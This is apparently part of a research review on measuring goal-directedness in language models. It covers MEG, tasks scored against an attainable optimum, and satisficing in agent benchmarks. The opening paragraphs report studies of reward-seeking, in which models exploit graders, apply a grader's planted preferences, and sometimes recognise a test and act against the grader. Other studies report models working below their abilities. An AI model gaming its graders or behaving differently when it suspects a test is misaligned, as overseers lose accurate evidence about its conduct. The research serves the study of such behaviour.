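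Reasoning length can be varied without changing the weights. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of six frontier models from low to high, the exploit rate rose in all six, but the error bars overlapped for three. Two Claude models exploited at least as often with no reasoning as with high effort. Because the effect was weak and uneven, longer reasoning probably explains some but not all of the difference between a reasoning model and a reference that answers directly, though these were not the same models as in the four pairs.

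Højmark and colleagues checked several such explanations for the coding-style results. The grader's growing advantage remained when they compared samples with similar amounts of reasoning. The late snapshot mentioned the invented preferences more often than the early one. Among the samples with the longest reasoning in ten of the tests, the rates were about 11% and 1%. They therefore repeated the analysis using only samples in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, and the advantage still grew. This control is weak because it kept at most 1.1% of the early snapshot's samples in any of those ten tests. When asked directly, all four snapshots recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly, so they differ in how often they apply those preferences to a task. This tendency could be part of reward-seeking, or a separate skill that makes reward-seeking easier to see.

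More training can also make a model worse at a skill the measurement depends on. Højmark and colleagues tried a less resource-intensive method that stated the grader's and the rival's preferences in the prompt. Both snapshots shifted toward the grader, but the late one did not consistently shift more. With the preferences in the user's message, the gap was 56 points for the early snapshot and 69 for the late one when the rival was users, and 50 and 48 points when it was the leadership. With the preferences in the system or developer instructions, the early snapshot had the larger gaps. The late snapshot also did worse on IFEval, a standard test of following instructions, so it may have been less responsive to anything written in the prompt.

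Højmark and colleagues trust the document-based method more, because a prompt that openly sets two parties against each other looks like a test, and the late snapshot reasons more about tests. In some transcripts, a model recognized the conflict as a test and deliberately chose against the grader, but such clear cases were rare. The researchers also note that the document-based method gives the order they expected, with the late snapshot more reward-seeking. That is weaker support, because they were trying to find out the order. Both methods had recovered preferences that the researchers planted, so the validation tests do not explain why the methods disagree about o3.

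## Comparing a model with the best choice available to it

Comparing checkpoints shows how far training has moved a model, but a maximizer is defined only by its options and their scores. When researchers can calculate the best attainable outcome, as Ge and colleagues did for gambles, they can compare the model with that instead of an earlier checkpoint. The two comparisons can lead to opposite verdicts on the same model.

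### Two tasks with opposite verdicts

Suppose a model plans delivery routes and is scored on the money each plan saves. The best possible plan saves $1,000. The final model always finds a plan that saves $500, which the base model does once in 1,024 tries. In a second task, the model chooses between two suppliers who sell identical goods at different prices. The base model picks the cheaper one 60% of the time, and the final model always does.

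| Task | Base model does as well | Bits against the base model | Share of the attainable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery routes | 1 in 1,024 tries | 10 | 50% |
| Suppliers | 60% of tries | 0.74 | 100% |

A model's bits depend on how rarely the base model does as well, while its share of the attainable score depends on how much better it could have done. If the base model finds the $1,000 plan once in a million tries, a maximizer would reach about 20 bits on the route task. On the supplier task, a maximizer can't exceed 0.74 bits. If the SFT model finds a $500 plan half the time, using it as the reference instead of the base model cuts the result from 10 bits to 1 but leaves the share at 50%.

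If a model's plan saves $500 and the best available plan saves $1,000, the model achieves 50% of the possible savings, measured from zero. Measured from a randomly chosen plan that saves $400, the model has gained $100 out of a possible $600, or one-sixth. Any such share needs a lower reference point as well as an optimum.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) take uniform random choice as the lower reference point. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), has three steps:

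1. Choose a utility function U, which scores outcomes.
2. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
3. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts the system's actual choices, and compare its predictions with those of uniform random choice.

For a single decision among n options, the policies in step 2 have the same form as the formula for gambles:

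π_β(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / (sum of exp(β·U(a′)) over all options a′)

MEG = max over β of E_π[ log π_β(a) − log(1/n) ]

Here β is decisiveness, as it was for gambles, rather than the strength of a KL penalty.

In the paper's example, a mouse can move toward some cheese (utility +1) or away from it (utility −1), and it moves toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is 0.69, which predicts exactly that 80% rate. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50 under this policy and −0.69 under uniform choice, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, and so does one that always moves away, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a policy of always moving away a negative score.

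MEG also equals the policy's KL divergence from uniform choice minus its smallest KL divergence from any of the policies π_β. The subtraction removes the part of the policy's divergence from uniform choice that the utility function doesn't predict. Suppose three options have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. A model that always picks the middle one has a KL divergence of 1.10 nats from uniform choice, the same as a model that always picks the best. But no π_β gives the middle option more than a one-in-three chance, so the first model's MEG is zero. MEG therefore provides no evidence that a satisficer that always takes an acceptable middle option is pursuing U.

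Uniform choice is itself a reference, and a different one would change the scores. If we used a mouse that already moved toward the cheese 80% of the time, the first mouse would score zero and the perfect mouse 0.22 nats. For text, a uniform reference credits any fluent sentence with hundreds of bits. MacDermott and colleagues add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text gives little information, because with enough freedom in choosing U, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score.

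Their grid-world experiments show that MEG can also vary among policies that are all optimal. The agent had to reach a goal region while a wind sometimes pushed it toward a cliff. When they widened the region from one square to two, three and four, the optimal policy's score went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9, because reaching an easier goal provides less evidence of deliberate pursuit. Small errors also lower the score sharply. In a related experiment in the same grid, a policy that acted at random 10% of the time scored 2.4.

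Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take this point further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, and wandering looks the same as searching. MEG then gives every policy a score of zero, which is also the highest possible score, so they count all policies as equally goal-directed. They also ask how an observer could tell whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just food. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical. They conclude that such scores show only how well a formal model fits a system. This is a good reason not to treat a MEG score as a fact about the mouse alone, but a weaker objection to comparing two mice on one stated utility function.

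### What a model's own abilities would allow

A model can miss the optimum because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these causes by replacing the true optimum with the best result the model's own abilities would allow:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

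A model that fully uses its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. To estimate the model's ability, Everitt and colleagues had it measure one block as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest.

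With five blocks between 5 and 10 cm, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair 17.5 cm. If the simulated agent averages 17 cm and the model's real towers average 16 cm, the model scores 0.5, because 16 cm is halfway between the random average and the simulated agent's. A model that averaged 17 cm would score 1, even though its towers would average 0.5 cm less than the best possible.

In three other tasks, the goal was to make two towers of nearly equal height. The first required only working out the arrangement, the second also required building the towers despite random disturbances, and the third added measuring the blocks. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all from early 2025 or before. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though they seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks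 that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway.

Models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable. Conversation length explained only part of the shortfall, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps within one conversation. Adding "really go for it" to the prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But even with encouragement, the model performed well below its abilities.

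The main weakness is that the ability estimate also comes from the model's behavior. If a model settles for one rough reading even when measuring is its only job, its estimated ability will be low, and it can get the score for full goal-directedness, 1, on the larger task while doing far less than it could. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones. They also note that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, whereas training may have taught the models to keep answers short, which conflicts with careful measurement. They left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's responses.

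Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, in mazes small enough for the researchers to compute the shortest path. The model chose worse moves as the mazes grew larger and had more walls. When it had to fetch a key to open a door, 98.7% of its moves were optimal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. Because poor moves could come from limited ability, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that extract information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Some errors may therefore reflect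 a wrong map rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

### Adding better options

If examining options takes no time or effort, a maximizer never does worse with more options, and it always switches when a better one is added. A satisficer may stop before finding the better option. Adding options can therefore distinguish the two, even if both made the same choice from a shorter list.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), assistant agents ordered meals for simulated customers from restaurants run by other agents. The prompt told the assistants to maximize a score equal to the value of a meal that met the request, minus its price. The researchers could therefore compute the best order for every customer. When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of 3, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted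 only a few restaurants, no matter how many they saw.

The agents also accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, which the paper describes as "satisficing with the first acceptable offer". That is weaker evidence than the fall in benefit, because a maximizer would lose nothing by taking the first proposal if all the proposals were equally good. A pure satisficer would have little reason to do much worse with a longer list, so the large declines suggest that the extra restaurants confused some models. The paper proposes that long conversations with unsuitable restaurants filled up the agents' context.

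The tasks in *Failing to Explore* (2026) deliberately include traps, mediocre solutions that the model can find early, while the best solutions take more search. Models often settled for a trap and used their remaining attempts poorly. Because a better solution exists and the model has attempts left to look for it, stopping early looks more like satisficing here than in the marketplace. The model may still be bad at judging whether more search would help.

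### Raising the stakes

Another test keeps the options the same and changes what the model stands to gain. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or lives saved in different countries. They fitted a ranking for each model, which predicted 94% of its choices on held-out pairs. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an invented competition, telling each model that winning would fund an outcome either high or low in that model's ranking.

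A panel of language models that did not see the promises preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Direct instructions to try harder raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%, so the models had room to improve. Without that room, they could not have responded to higher stakes, whatever they valued. The result is good evidence that the rankings did not drive the quality of the work, though a model that thought the sponsor was fictional might have behaved the same way.

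*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) also found no detectable effect from offers of money when it gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort. This test had less room to show an effect, because the models already averaged at least 90% on four of the tasks and a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer left them little scope to work longer.

### Unclear scores, unknown optima and limited ability

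All these tests require somebody to specify the score. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels. Five of them almost always took the first hotel listed. Among the rest, more capable models generally chose more consistently, but they differed in what they favored. GPT-5.4's bookings averaged $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini's $393 on the same tasks. Kireyev estimates that GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for an extra point of review score, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano would pay $500. Without knowing how much a traveler cares about reviews, we can't say which of them booked the better hotel, so a model that chooses consistently may be making the wrong trade-off.

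These comparisons also require a known optimum, which few practical tasks have. When the optimum is unknown, the result of a search with the same budget can serve as a lower limit on what the model could have achieved. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents that tried to make a language model run faster did worse than an automated search with a matched budget. The agents chose vLLM, a popular program for running such models, in 169 of 180 runs, and the median run restarted its server only once. The search result shows that the agents could have done better, but not how far they were from the best possible result.

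Even when the score and the optimum are known, limited ability can make a maximizer look like a satisficer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents spent less than half of their budgets for language model calls. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper again. The study attributes this to the agents' poor sense of how much they could do in the remaining time, although it looks like settling for a poor result.

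Limited planning can also disguise what a model values. In the public-goods game with partners who never forgive, a player who values only its total points but plans one round ahead withholds at once, so it looks like a player who cares only about immediate gains. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) therefore estimates preferences and decision errors together. Its model of the player includes the weight the player gives to the future, the chance that it plans only one step ahead, and its tendencies to choose inconsistently or repeat itself. This model predicted new choices better than one that assumed optimal planning, and when fitted to one social dilemma, it kept some predictive value in others. Preferences estimated from standard questionnaire-style tests did not consistently predict behavior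 in the games. The method still depends on assumptions about what the player expects its partner to do, and a wrong assumption could be mistaken for a preference.
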